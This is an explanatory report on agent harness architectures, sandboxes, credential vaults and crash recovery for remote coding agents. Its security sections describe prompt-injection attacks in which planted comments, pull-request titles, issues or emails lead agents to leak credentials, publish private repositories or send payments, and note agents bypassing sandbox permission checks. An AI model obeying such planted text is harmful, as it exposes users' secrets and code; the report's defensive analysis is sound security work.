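# Running AI agents away from the user's device: remote harnesses, virtual machines and control of several devices

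## What is an agent harness, and where can it run?

An AI agent is a language model joined to a program, called a harness, that lets it act. The harness sends the model instructions, carries out the actions requested in the model's text output (such as running a command or editing a file), returns the results, and repeats this until the task ends. The best-documented harnesses write and repair software: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and the agents of Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. A harness can run on the user's computer or on a remote server, from which it can direct work on a rented machine, on the user's laptop or on several devices at once. Where the harness runs largely determines which company holds the user's files and what happens to a task when the user closes their laptop.

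### Model, harness and loop

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a function that takes in a context, usually text or images, and returns an output. On its own, a model keeps no record between calls and cannot open a file. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) therefore argues that a model becomes an agent only inside a layer that supplies at least memory to carry state across calls and tools to act with.

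The term "harness" for that layer is recent, and its definition is still unsettled. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven systems, credits a series of posts from the software company LangChain in early 2026 with popularising the formula "Agent = Model + Harness". It counts everything except the model as the harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) is stricter, requiring four parts to be present while the task runs: a loop, an interface to tools, a way to manage what enters and leaves the model's context, and control mechanisms such as limits and checks. By that definition, a bare script that calls a model repeatedly with no limits is not a harness, though many engineers would probably still call it one.

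A narrower definition of "harness" is more useful for explaining where things run. OpenAI's developer guide *Sandbox Agents* separates the harness from what it calls compute. The harness runs the loop, calls the model, handles approvals and keeps the state of the run. Compute is where files change and commands execute. The two can be on different machines. From here on, this report uses "harness" in this narrower sense.

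### One task through the loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to "fix the failing test and send me the result". A test here is a small program that checks whether other code behaves as it should. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the cycle inside Codex CLI, the version of Codex that runs in a terminal on the user's own computer. The request would go through that cycle roughly as follows.

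The harness first assembles a prompt from the user's sentence, standing instructions, a list of the available tools, the folders the agent may write to, and the name of the current folder. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns a tool call, a structured request for an action. In this case, the call names the tool "shell" and gives a command that runs the tests. The harness executes the command, appends the output, including the error message, to the prompt, and queries the model again. The next three tool calls might open the faulty file, change a line in it, and rerun the tests. This cycle, called the agent loop, stops when the model returns an ordinary message with no tool call, perhaps reporting that the test now passes. The main product of the run is the changed file on the disk.

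Each request to the model includes the whole conversation so far. If each step adds 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the hundredth request contains 100,000 tokens, and the hundred requests together total about five million. Bolin acknowledges that the data sent grows quadratically. However, the provider can reuse its earlier computation when a new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, and with that reuse the model's work grows only linearly. When the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. The harness does this bookkeeping and also keeps the session log, the stored record of model calls, tool calls and results. Codex's requests don't rely on the server to store earlier ones, so the harness's own copy of the conversation connects one step to the next.

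A sandbox is a restricted environment in which the agent's commands run. It may not cover every tool. Codex, for example, applies its sandbox only to its own shell tool. Tools that the user adds through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting outside tools to a harness, must enforce their own limits. A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on an account or system.

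In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in content that an agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them. For example, a comment in a downloaded software library could contain an instruction to send the project's code to an outside address. If an agent opened the file, its harness would put the comment into the same prompt as the user's request. How much the attacker gains depends on which credentials the agent can use and which addresses its machine can contact.

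### What "local" means

OpenAI describes Codex CLI as a local agent, but it sends its requests over the internet to a server that runs the model. In Bolin's example, the agent needs to print a project's README file. The harness runs the command on the laptop, then sends the file's text to the server in the next request. "Local" means only that the agent loop runs on the user's device, so choosing a local agent does not by itself keep code on the laptop. In the ordinary setup, the provider receives whatever the agent reads, although Codex accepts any compatible server address, so a user with a suitable model at home could run that part locally too.

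### Five arrangements

The simplest arrangement runs both the loop and the actions on one computer, as Codex CLI does. Adding a phone doesn't have to change this. With Claude Code's Remote Control feature, according to Anthropic, the phone and web interfaces only connect to a session on the user's machine, which has to stay on.

Cursor also has a feature called Remote Control, but the name doesn't reliably indicate where the loop runs, because Cursor has changed the design. Product Compass' *Cursor Remote Control* dates the first version to July 28, 2026. That version moved the loop to Cursor's servers and left the tools on the user's computer. In its October 6 changelog, Cursor announced a different design in which the agent stays on the computer and the phone app connects to it. Cursor's guide to the phone app still described the July version in late October.

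The loop can also run on the user's device while the agent's commands run on another machine. Purdue University's research computing centre recommends this to most people who want to use agents with its cluster, a large shared computer. In the setup described in Purdue RCAC's *Local, Targeting the Cluster*, the harness on the laptop starts a small bridge program, which executes commands on the cluster over SSH, the standard encrypted login to a remote machine. The bridge uses the user's existing keys and needs no software on the cluster. The agent can do exactly what the user can do over SSH. This limit is clear but not tight, because the agent can delete anything the user's account can delete. If the failing test belongs to a project on the cluster, the test runs there while the loop and its log remain on the laptop.

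In Cursor's Cloud Agents, both halves run somewhere other than the user's computer. Cursor's *Security overview* divides a run into six stages, and the example goes through all six.

1. **Start.** The user types "fix the failing test and send me the result" into Slack, the web app or the code editor.
2. **Provision.** Cursor creates a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, for this agent alone. It copies the project's repository (the code and its history) into the machine.
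3. **Run.** The agent runs the test, edits the code and runs the test again. It does not pause for approval of each command, and it streams its progress to the user.
4. **Persist.** Cursor saves the conversation and any artifacts, such as a recorded demonstration, to storage that it manages, so that the user can review or resume the run.
5. **Hand off.** The agent uploads its changes as a separate branch and opens a draft pull request, a proposed change that a person reviews before it joins the main code. "The result" reaches the user in this form.
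6. **Recycle.** Once the run has gone idle, Cursor hibernates the virtual machine and later deletes it.

The copy in stage two comes from the hosted repository, not the user's disk. Anthropic warns users of Claude Code's cloud sessions, which work the same way, to upload their local commits first. If the user broke the test an hour ago and has not uploaded the change, a cloud agent will find nothing to fix. According to Product Compass, a cloud machine also lacks local services and any file outside the repository. After stage six, Cursor still keeps copies of the machine's disk, including the code, until 90 days pass without use. It keeps the transcript until someone deletes it.

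Credentials reach the agent differently here than on a laptop. The agent accesses the code through an app that an administrator installs on the organisation's GitHub or GitLab account, and it can open only repositories that the person who started it could open. Cursor keeps other secrets in an encrypted store and passes them to the virtual machine when a run begins. A team can mark a secret so that Cursor removes its value from the transcript and the model never receives it.

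Cursor's pages differ slightly on where the loop runs. The *Security overview* puts the agent in the virtual machine, whereas the table in *Choose where Cloud Agents run*, as of late November 2026, puts only the tool calls there and the loop in "Cursor cloud". Either way, the loop runs on Cursor's side. Whether it should share a machine with the work is a separate design question, and Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* argues for separating the two.

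The fourth arrangement reverses Purdue's by running the agent loop remotely and the tools on the user's machine. In Cursor's *My Machines*, as of mid-November 2026, the user starts a device client, which Cursor calls a worker, on a laptop or other machine. The worker opens an outbound connection to Cursor, so the user does not have to open the firewall to incoming traffic. Cursor's harness queries the model and sends each tool call over that connection, and the worker executes it and returns the output. The agent works in the user's own copy of the code, so it can find the test that the user broke an hour ago. If a request names both a machine and a repository, Cursor rejects it unless the two match, so that the agent does not edit the wrong project.

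Companies tend to choose this arrangement because a policy requires their code to stay on their own hardware, but it only partly satisfies such a policy. The working copy stays there. Pertschuk acknowledges in *Run cloud agents on machines you manage* that tool outputs return to Cursor for the next model call and may contain code. Cursor may also store the transcripts. The worker uploads artifacts such as screenshots to storage that Cursor manages, unless the user blocks the addresses. The machine uses its own credentials and receives none from Cursor's store, but when an MCP tool connects over the web, Cursor's servers make the connection and handle the sign-in.

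In the last arrangement, one loop sends tool calls to several devices within a single task. It might reproduce the failure on a Linux server, check the repair on a Mac and deliver the result to a phone. OpenAI documents a similar arrangement, in which one harness directs a workflow while separate sandboxes each hold the files and tools for their part of it. Cursor's Projects, in beta in November 2026, is also similar. Each Project has a coordinating agent on its own cloud computer, and that agent starts a local agent on the user's machine when something needs testing there. This makes Projects closer to a group of agents under one coordinator than to a single loop controlling several devices. UFO3, a research system from Microsoft, directly addresses tasks that span several devices.

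The table sets the five side by side. Its last row describes the general design and no particular product.

| Arrangement | Loop | Files | Credentials | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local loop, local actions (Codex CLI, Bolin) | User's computer | User's computer | User's computer | User's computer, with a copy of the conversation in each request to the model |
| Local loop, remote machine (cluster bridge, Purdue RCAC) | User's laptop | Cluster | SSH keys on the laptop | User's laptop |
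| Remote loop, cloud virtual machine (Cloud Agents, Cursor) | Cursor's cloud | Copy in Cursor's virtual machine | Cursor's encrypted store, then the virtual machine | Cursor's servers |
| Remote loop, user's own machine (My Machines, Cursor) | Cursor's cloud | User's machine | User's machine; Cursor's servers for web-based tools | Cursor's servers |
| One loop, several devices | A server or one of the devices | Spread over the devices | Usually on each device | With the loop |

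In every row, the log is stored where the loop runs, and the files are stored where the actions happen. The location of credentials varies. They are kept with the loop in Purdue's bridge, in a vendor's store for Cloud Agents, and mostly on the machine that performs the actions in My Machines, so a buyer has to ask about them separately.

### Why people move the loop

The most common reason to run an agent away from the user's device is that laptops sleep. In February 2026, Anthropic added scheduled tasks to Cowork, its general-purpose desktop agent. Willison (2026) pointed out that these tasks ran only while the computer was awake and the app was open; a task due at any other time waited. Cursor advertises that users can avoid this problem by moving a session from the local machine to the cloud, where it continues with the laptop closed.

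People also want to run many agents at once. Jonas Nelle and Alexi Robbins, who lead Cursor's engineering for such agents, made this case in a May 2026 talk. According to the programme note, Anthropic's *Giving coding agents their own computers* (2026), local agents compete for one machine's resources and stall at one or two tasks at a time, so Cursor gave each agent its own virtual machine. Those agents create over 30 percent of the pull requests that Cursor merges internally, according to the note, or over 60 percent, according to Pertschuk. Both are a vendor's figures for its own use of its product. They show heavy use, but a count of merged changes is weak evidence of how good the changes were or how much human repair they needed.

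Both benefits require moving the actions off the user's device as well as the loop. A My Machines worker has a remote loop, but it still stops work when the laptop goes to sleep, because its tool calls run on the laptop. Several agents set up this way on one laptop would still compete for its processor.

The same holds for the third reason, which is to keep the agent away from personal files. An agent in a fresh virtual machine has access to one repository, but not to family photographs or saved passwords. Cursor argues that an unattended agent in an isolated machine, with restricted network access and few permissions, can be under tighter control than one on a developer's laptop, where full internet access and elevated privileges are normal. This comparison is fair if those restrictions are in place, but Cursor's Cloud Agents have internet access by default, so a team that wants to restrict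 it has to change the settings.

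## Should the harness run inside or outside the machine where the work is done?

A remote agent's harness can run inside the sandbox, next to the code it works on, or on a separate server that sends commands to the sandbox. Either way, the user's laptop can be off. For one person running short tasks, running the harness inside is simpler and usually good enough. A service that many people share, or whose agents use valuable credentials, has stronger reasons to keep the harness outside. The most important security measure, keeping credentials away from the code the agent runs, works in both designs but takes more effort when the harness is inside.

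### The two designs

Luzzardi's *The Agent Harness Belongs Outside the Sandbox* describes both designs. In the inside design, the harness runs its loop in the same container as the project. A container is an isolated group of processes that shares its host's operating-system kernel. To run the failing test from the earlier example, the harness starts an ordinary process on its own machine and reads the error. It also sends requests to the model from inside the container, and the agent's notes and standing instructions are files on the same disk. Claude Code works this way on a laptop, and it works much the same way when installed in a rented container.

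In the outside design, the loop runs on the builder's own server. To run the test, the harness sends the command to the sandbox over the network, and the sandbox returns the output. *The two patterns by which agents connect sandboxes* (Chase, 2026) calls this "sandbox as tool", because the harness treats the sandbox like any other tool. Cursor's My Machines is a version of this design that uses the user's own computer instead of a sandbox.

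### The case for keeping everything together

Luzzardi argues for running the harness outside the machine but concedes that running it inside is easier to reason about, because there is one container, one filesystem and one lifetime. The harness and the test use the same files, so the builder has nothing to synchronize across machines. Anthropic began with the inside design for Managed Agents, its service for hosting other companies' agents. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (April 2026), this let the harness edit files directly and spared engineers from designing interfaces between services.

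Existing harnesses also work unchanged inside the machine. A builder can install Claude Code in a container, pass it each user's prompt as a command and send back the response. Rivet's *Run Your Harness Outside the Sandbox* acknowledges that many companies start this way because it is simple. Chase adds that the hosted agent then closely matches the one developers run on their own machines, which should make faults easier to reproduce.

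Anthropic's *Hosting the Agent SDK* describes in detail how to run the harness inside the machine where the work is done. The SDK, a toolkit for building agents on Claude Code's harness, gives each session its own process, with a shell, a working folder and a transcript on the local disk. Anthropic suggests starting with 1 GiB of memory, 5 GiB of disk and one processor per agent. By default, the transcript, the agent's memory files and any work in the folder disappear when the container restarts or moves to another server. Developers can copy transcripts to outside storage during the run, but this leaves out the memory files and the work, and the SDK drops any batch of entries it cannot deliver. Tying a session to the life of its container therefore suits an hour-long job in a disposable container much better than a session that someone expects to resume next week.

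A harness inside the machine can also run commands without a trip across the network. Chase considers latency the main drawback of the outside design, especially for work with many small commands. Rivet puts the extra delay at roughly 10 milliseconds per tool call when the harness and sandbox share a data centre. At that rate, 300 tool calls would add three seconds, which few users would notice in a long task. Rivet does not explain how it obtained the figure, and the delay would be longer if the sandbox were on another continent.

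### Why Anthropic took its container apart

Most of the published arguments for running the harness outside come from companies with related products to sell. Anthropic sells Managed Agents, and Rivet sells infrastructure for running loops outside sandboxes. Chase writes for LangChain, which sells tools for building agents, and his reviewers included people from E2B and Runloop, which rent out sandboxes. Luzzardi's company, Mendral, is a customer for such infrastructure. It builds an agent shared by many engineers in an organisation, and Luzzardi lists several problems it has not solved.

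Anthropic's case for running the harness outside the container rests on problems with its own first version, which ran it inside. When a container failed, its session was lost. When one stopped responding, engineers had to get it working again. They could observe it only through a stream of events, in which a harness bug, a lost network packet and a failed container all looked the same. To learn more, they had to open a shell inside the container, but it often held users' data, so in practice they could not debug it. Anthropic had also built the harness on the assumption that everything it worked on would be in the same container, so customers who wanted Claude to work inside a private cloud network had to connect that network to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves.

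Anthropic responded by separating the session log, the harness and the sandbox, and connecting them with a small set of calls. The failing test shows how they fit together.

When the user's request arrives, the harness reads the session log and queries the model. No sandbox has to exist yet. Once the model issues a tool call to run the tests, the harness calls `provision({resources})`, which builds a container from a standard recipe. It then calls `execute(name, input)` with the tool's name and the test command, and receives a string. The harness records events in the log with `emitEvent(id, event)` as it works. If the container dies, the harness treats the failure as a tool-call error and passes it to the model, which can retry in a new container. If the harness crashes, a replacement starts with `wake(sessionId)`, fetches the log with `getSession(id)` and resumes from the last event. The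 next section examines this kind of recovery.

The `execute` call is designed to take text and return text, so the harness does not depend on what kind of machine is at the other end and can use several at once. The separate log also helps with long tasks, where a harness that shortens the conversation may discard something the model needs later. In Managed Agents, shortening changes only what the model receives. The full record stays in the log, and the harness can fetch any part of it with `getEvents()`, such as the events leading up to an edit.

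The split also made the service respond sooner. In the old design, every session waited for a container to start and copy the repository before sending its first request to the model, even if the task needed no commands. Anthropic reports that the time to first token, the delay between accepting work and producing the first output, fell by roughly 60% at the median and by over 90% at the 95th percentile (the delay that only one session in twenty exceeds).

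These are the company's own figures, and it gives neither the delays in seconds nor the mix of tasks. It compared the new design with one that set up a container for every session. Keeping a pool of containers ready would presumably have achieved some of the same gain. The figures also don't measure how quickly the agent finishes. A session that runs tests still needs a container, although Anthropic wrote in June that the container now starts while the model begins reasoning, so some of the wait overlaps with the reasoning.

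If the harness runs outside the sandbox, the sandbox can also be suspended when it isn't needed. According to Luzzardi, the agent spends most of a session waiting for the model or for automated tests on another server. Mendral suspends its sandboxes during these waits, and its provider, Blaxel, resumes them in 25 milliseconds. If the harness ran inside, suspending the sandbox would stop the agent's loop too. The saving may be small, however. Anthropic estimates that a minimal container costs about $0.05 per hour, while a long session can use several dollars' worth of tokens. Suspension would save more on large machines, or where thousands of sessions are idle.

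### How a planted comment steals a key

The failing test example also shows why builders worry about credentials when the harness runs inside the machine. The harness needs a key to call the model. In the basic Agent SDK setup, it reads the key from an environment variable, a named value that other programs in the container may also be able to read. If a GitHub token is stored there too, a theft could happen as follows.

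1. The agent opens the source of a downloaded library to find out why the test fails. An attacker has planted a comment there, which tells the reader to run a "diagnostic" command that prints the environment and sends it to a web address.
2. The model follows the comment and requests the command.
3. The harness runs the command in its own container, where the environment includes both credentials.
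4. The attacker receives them and can use them from any computer, even after the session has ended.

Anthropic found that an attacker could steal tokens from its original container just by convincing Claude to read its own environment. The attacker could then use the tokens to start new sessions without the original restrictions. Claude might refuse to read the environment, but if it doesn't, nothing in this setup protects the tokens.

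Egress control limits which outside addresses a machine may contact, but it would not stop a leak through a service that the agent needs for its work. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a 2026 attack called Comment and Control, in which a crafted pull-request title hijacked several coding agents on automated build systems. The agents leaked the repository's secrets through the code-hosting service itself.

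*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) traces such thefts to the agent's ability to both use and reveal the same credential. Most of these credentials are bearer secrets, which work for anyone who holds them. A defence therefore has to let the agent use a credential without being able to read it.

### Using a credential without reading it

Anthropic uses two methods. The first ties the credential to a resource. When a Managed Agents sandbox starts, the service uses a repository's access token to copy the code and then builds the token into the sandbox's link to that repository. The agent can download and upload changes without handling the token. Anthropic does not explain how it hides the token from other commands in the sandbox. Those commands could read the token if it were stored as plain text in the project's settings.

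The second method keeps credentials in a vault, an encrypted store outside the sandbox, and puts a proxy between the agent and the outside service. When the model calls an MCP tool, the proxy receives a token that identifies the session and fetches the matching credential from the vault. The proxy then makes the call, so neither the sandbox nor the harness receives the credential.

Many command-line programs, however, read their key from an environment variable. For these, Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes storing a meaningless placeholder string under the key's usual name. When a request leaves the sandbox for an approved address, Anthropic's system replaces the placeholder with the real key. In the theft above, step three would print only the placeholder, which is useless to the attacker. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a similar substitution for its own sandboxes.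 *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for AI agents in healthcare, instead puts the keys in a second container that runs beside the agent's and adds them to outgoing requests.

How much protection a placeholder gives depends on its settings. Anthropic can substitute the real key in a request's headers, where most services expect it, or in the body, which often contains text the agent has been working with. If body substitution is on, an attacker might persuade the agent to post the placeholder as a comment on an approved site, and the published comment would contain the real key. Anthropic calls using only headers the narrower choice, but it enables both unless the builder specifies one.

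Some programs do not work with placeholders. Amazon's cloud service, for example, requires a signature computed from the key, and a signature computed from the placeholder is invalid. Other programs exchange a key for a temporary token. Anthropic's system replaces text only in outgoing requests, so the new token arrives in the sandbox in readable form. Anthropic advises builders to make the exchange themselves and store the resulting token in the vault.

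Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a vault built by their own company, Corvic. From inside its sandbox, they searched environment variables and common file locations for credentials, sent requests to three services that repeat back whatever they receive, and tried to use a GitHub credential elsewhere. All 16 checks passed: they found no exposed credential, and an authorised GitHub request still succeeded. Separately, the vault put one provider's key in the wrong part of a request, so the call failed, but nothing leaked. The test usefully checks the basic mechanism, but it was small and did not cover redirected requests or a compromised destination.

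Pluto Security (2026), an outside firm, examined Managed Agents from within during its April beta. It called the vault the platform's strongest security property but found that the agent could still read ordinary environment variables, mounted files and its own system prompt. The vault does not protect a key that a builder pastes into any of these.

Redaction, which removes secrets from text after they have appeared, is a weaker backup. Kenney and colleagues note that a key pasted into a chat can spread to the conversation history, logs, stored memories and error messages. They recommend stripping login headers, cookies and signed web addresses from logs. Software that looks for known key formats can miss keys in other formats, and cleaning a log does not retrieve a key that has already left the sandbox. Once a key has leaked, replacing it is safer than relying on redaction.

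None of this requires the harness to run outside. Anthropic also recommends a proxy when all of Claude Code runs inside a container, and the proxy can hold the key for model calls as well. This setup takes more work because the proxy must decrypt encrypted web traffic before adding a key, so the builder has to install a special certificate in the container. Some programs also ignore proxy settings and try to connect directly. An outside harness can avoid much of this because the tools that need credentials can run beside it on a trusted server.

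### What an agent can still do with access

An agent that cannot read a token can still misuse the access the token gives. Ganesan cites a 2025 attack on an agent that used GitHub through an MCP tool. An attacker posted a malicious issue (a public report about a project) that led the agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents in a public pull request. One token covered every repository the user could reach. Limiting the token to the public repository would have prevented this, but keeping it in a vault would not have, because the attacker never needed to see it.

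This is called a confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program with legitimate authority into using that authority on their behalf. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), an agent receives a request to summarise invoices in an inbox. One email contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes the task to a finance agent but leaves out the read-only restriction. The payment tool then receives a valid credential and sends the money. The payment service can confirm that the credential is genuine, but it cannot detect that the instruction came from an email. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) therefore lists this misuse and token theft as separate threats.

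Kenney and colleagues scored risks with and without a vault, multiplying likelihood by impact for a maximum of 25. The risk from a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4. The risk from a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15, and prompt injection from 25 to 12. These scores are judgments rather than measurements, but the pattern is plausible because a vault does not narrow what a valid token allows.

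Keeping the key from the agent makes an attack easier to contain. A thief can use a stolen key from anywhere until it expires or someone cancels it. A hijacked agent without the key must act through its session and the proxy, which can block destinations, limit how often the agent makes requests and log what it does. To limit the damage a hijacked agent can still do, Kenney and colleagues recommend separate identities for reading and writing, fixed rules that check each request outside the model, and human approval for actions such as deletion.

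Anthropic is wary of relying on narrow tokens because this assumes the model cannot find harmful uses for limited access, an assumption that weakens as models improve. This is a good reason to hide tokens, but they should still be narrow, because their permissions determine what a hijacked agent can do. Ganesan objects that a secret in a vault is still a bearer secret, so anyone who stole it could use it. Ganesan proposes combining keys that cannot leave secure hardware with a person's signed statement of what the agent may do, but has not yet built a full implementation.

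Running the harness outside the sandbox offers some protection against misuse that a vault alone does not. Rivet argues that an agent can work around permission checks inside its own sandbox but cannot reach checks on a separate server. Ganesan's list of incidents supports this concern, since in some attacks on coding agents, settings files in a repository bypassed the prompts that ask whether the user trusts it. Nuno Campos of Witan Labs, whom Chase quotes, says that when the harness runs inside, no part of the agent can have more privileges than its shell. If the harness can fetch any web page, so can any code that the model writes. An outside harness can offer the model a web-fetch tool while the sandbox stays offline. An attacker could still misuse the tool, but the harness can check every request.

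Luzzardi goes too far in concluding that an outside harness leaves "no permission model to enforce". The project's code is still in the sandbox, and *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* notes that even a correctly isolated process can carry out an unauthorised destructive operation in its own workspace. Some credentials may also remain in the sandbox. Anthropic's *Security model* explains that when customers run the sandbox themselves, the program that collects work from Anthropic needs a key, which the customer has to protect.

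### The cost of splitting the filesystem

When the harness and the sandbox are on different machines, there is no longer a single filesystem. Luzzardi's account of Mendral describes the problems this can cause. Harnesses such as Claude Code store skills (instructions that the agent reads when needed) and memories (notes from earlier work) as ordinary files. Mendral's sandboxes are disposable, so a note written in one disappears with it. Mendral's users also share these files, so if the agent learns in one session that a team always releases software from a particular branch, that information should be available in a colleague's later session.

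Mendral stores skills and memories permanently in a database, and its harness routes each file request by path. Requests for files under `/workspace` go to the sandbox, while those under `/skills` or `/memory` go to the database. The model uses the same read, write and edit tools for both. Mendral had considered copying the skill and memory files to a database at the end of each session, but sessions running at the same time would have worked from outdated copies and overwritten each other's changes.

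Separate memory tools would have been easier to build, and Mendral used them at first. Luzzardi says Mendral abandoned them because similar tools make the model more likely to choose the wrong one, and because AI companies probably train their models on harnesses with Claude Code's file tools, so models should handle those best. Both reasons are plausible, but Luzzardi reports no measurements for either.

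The routing fails when the agent uses the shell. If the model calls the read tool on `/skills/foo.md`, the harness can send the request to the database. But if the model runs `grep -r 'foo' /skills/` to search every file in the folder, the command runs in the sandbox, where that folder does not exist. The agent might then conclude that the team has no instructions on the subject. Mendral tells the model not to use the shell for these paths and scans commands for attempts to do so, but Luzzardi admits that neither measure is fully reliable.

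Shared memory also creates conflicts. If two sessions read the same note and each adds a different line, Mendral keeps whichever version arrives last, and the other session's line is lost. Making one session wait for the other would prevent this, but sessions could end up waiting for each other indefinitely. Luzzardi says that keeping the last version has been fine so far, but he expects it to break eventually.

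Mendral also gives up the convenience of a standard harness. New Claude Code features usually assume a local filesystem, so Mendral's engineers have to adapt each one before their agent can use it. A service that runs separate, short jobs for individual users would gain little from this work. But Mendral's users share an agent and its memory, so running the harness inside the machine would have required keeping many copies of the same files in sync.

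Shared and local files can also differ in Anthropic's own service. When a customer runs the sandbox, Anthropic keeps the shared memory on its servers and places a working copy in the sandbox. The customer can mark the memory as read-only to prevent changes from reaching the shared version, but shell commands can still alter the working copy, and the agent may read the altered text later in the session. Anthropic advises customers who cannot accept this to disable the shell for that agent and give it no custom tool that can write to the sandbox's files.

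## What keeps a remote agent working when servers and connections fail?

A remote agent can survive the loss of its server if a record of its progress is stored elsewhere and another server can continue from it. Engineers call this durable execution. It preserves the agent's place in a task well, but an action interrupted by a crash may still happen twice. It also can't help an agent that finishes without crashing but returns poor work because its machine is badly equipped.

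### What can interrupt a run

An agent on a laptop usually stops because the laptop goes to sleep or loses its connection. The harness, its log and the half-edited files normally survive, and the harness can resend its last request to the model when the laptop wakes or reconnects.

A remote agent keeps running when the user's Wi-Fi drops, and the user loses only the view of it. But the agent depends on machines that the user cannot see or restart. In *What we've learned building cloud agents*, Ma writes that Cursor's agents face outages at model providers, containers that need replacing, and rented servers that go down. A model outage also stops a local agent. The other two problems are specific to the cloud and are more likely to affect a long task than a short one.

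Software updates can also interrupt a remote agent. A laptop user can postpone an update until the agent has finished, but a provider has to release new versions while customers' runs are in progress. Luzzardi warns that an agent loop held only in a server's memory stops the first time the company releases a new version.

The stream that shows the agent's progress can also fail. If a step fails halfway through a message and then restarts, the user could see half of one message followed by all of another. ZenML's *Building and Operating Agentic AI Coding Products at Scale with Temporal* (2026), a summary of a talk by the Cursor engineer Jeremy Stribling, describes how Cursor labels each piece of the stream with the step that produced it. When a label shows that a step has restarted, Cursor rewinds the display to that point and replaces the abandoned text.

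Sandboxes also expire. AWS's *Compute* describes a platform that runs coding agents, harness included, in small virtual machines. Each session lasts at most eight hours and ends after 15 idle minutes unless the program inside keeps reporting that it is busy. The platform therefore runs the agent loop in the background so that the main program is always free to answer status checks. An optional disk keeps a stopped session's files for up to 14 days so that the session can resume, but it lacks the file locking that some build tools need, so the repository has to stay on a temporary disk. The agent's code changes survive only if it uploads them to the hosted repository before the machine disappears.

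### Recovering from a crash, step by step

Cursor runs its agent loop on Temporal, a commercial system for durable execution. Temporal divides a program into a workflow, which determines the next step, and activities, which carry out the steps. Calling the model and running a command are both activities. Temporal's *Activity Definition* and *idempotent distributed transactions* explain how the system recovers from a crash. For the failing test from earlier sections, the recovery would go roughly as follows.

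1. A server running the loop calls the model, which requests a test run. The server reports this result to Temporal, which saves it in a history of the run. The server then has the sandbox run the test and reports the output in the same way.
2. The server loses power during the next model call. The history now contains two finished steps but no result for the third.
3. Temporal cannot detect the crash directly. It waits for the step's time limit to pass and then assumes that the server has failed.
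4. Another server loads the history and runs the workflow's code from the beginning. Whenever the code reaches a finished step, the server uses the saved result, so it neither pays for the first model call again nor repeats the test.
5. The new server reaches the unfinished model call, starts it from scratch and carries on.

A short time limit in step three makes recovery faster, but a limit shorter than the work itself would restart steps that were going well. Long activities can send regular progress signals, called heartbeats, so that Temporal detects sooner when they stop. Luzzardi's company uses another service, Inngest, which doesn't require it to manage extra servers, and saves each turn of the loop as one step. Anthropic's Managed Agents resume from the last event in the session log.

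Replaying a history works only if the code makes the same choices as it did the first time. The replay uses the model's saved answers, so it doesn't matter that the model might answer differently if called again. But if an update to the workflow's code inserts a new step between two old ones, the history no longer matches the code, and the run can fail.

According to ZenML, Cursor first gave each agent a single workflow that never ended and waited for the user's next message. During an update, old and new servers took work from the same queue, so a workflow could switch between two versions of the code and break. Engineers also had to wait 90 minutes for the old servers to finish their steps. Cursor now uses a short workflow for each turn of the conversation, so fewer runs are in progress when the code changes. It also replays a sample of real histories against each proposed change and blocks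 the change if any of them fails.

The history restores the conversation but not the machine, so if the sandbox has also failed, the history may record an edit to a file that no longer exists. Cursor faces this problem routinely because it removes idle virtual machines to save money. When the user sends another message, Cursor creates a new machine, loads the agent's branch of the code and gives the model the earlier conversation. Any change outside that branch can be restored only from a saved copy of the disk.

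### How one email becomes two

Suppose the test now passes and the agent emails the result to the user. The mail service delivers the message, but the server that sent the request loses power before it can report success. Temporal's history contains no result for the email step, so once the time limit passes, another server repeats the step and the user receives a second email.

In *Does Temporal Cluster guarantee atomicity of function execution?*, the forum user andrey asked about this case. The reply confirmed that Temporal would run the step again, and suggested sending a heartbeat after the email so that the next attempt could skip it. This makes a duplicate email less likely, but the server could still fail between the email and the heartbeat. Recording success before sending is no better, since a crash between the two steps would mean the email was never sent.

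For this reason, Temporal promises in *Life Without Idempotency* only that an activity will run "at least once". The AI developer Mistral similarly warns that its own workflow service may retry after an attempt that has already taken partial effect.

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the harness attaches to a request, such as `run-482-step-17`. An operation is idempotent if repeating it doesn't change the result. Setting a support ticket to "closed" is idempotent, but adding a comment is not. The mail service would store the label when it accepted the first request. If the second server then sent the same request, the label would match the stored one and the service would send nothing.

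An idempotency key works only if the receiving service checks it. Temporal says most payment processors do. It suggests building the key from the run and activity identifiers, which together stay the same when Temporal retries a step but differ between runs.

A key made this way protects against Temporal's retries but not the model's. If the model receives an error and requests the email again, the harness treats the request as a new step with a new key. Asking the model to supply the key may not help either. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) reports a pilot of this approach with one small model and 17 interrupted tasks. The model tended to invent a new identifier for the same operation, and the keys did not detectably reduce harm.

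They also considered deriving the key from the content of the request, so that two identical requests would count as one. This would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of 30 recoveries that had caused harm. But in 30 recoveries, most of them harmless, it would also have matched repeats that the task required, such as adding a product to a shopping cart again after emptying it.

### When the service accepts no key

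In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models on six simulated services, including billing, email and social media, based on common industry practice. Of eleven kinds of action that were unsafe to repeat, only two accepted a key to prevent duplicates: charging a customer and posting on one of the social platforms. Sending email, commenting on tickets and starting a software deployment had no such protection. Real services vary, so a builder has to check each one.

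Without a key, an agent can look for evidence that the action happened, such as an email in the Sent folder, before trying again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that checking first reduced duplicates in every setting it tested. In Li's experiments, too, the six strongest models duplicated an action in only 0.5% of episodes where the action succeeded but the reply was lost.

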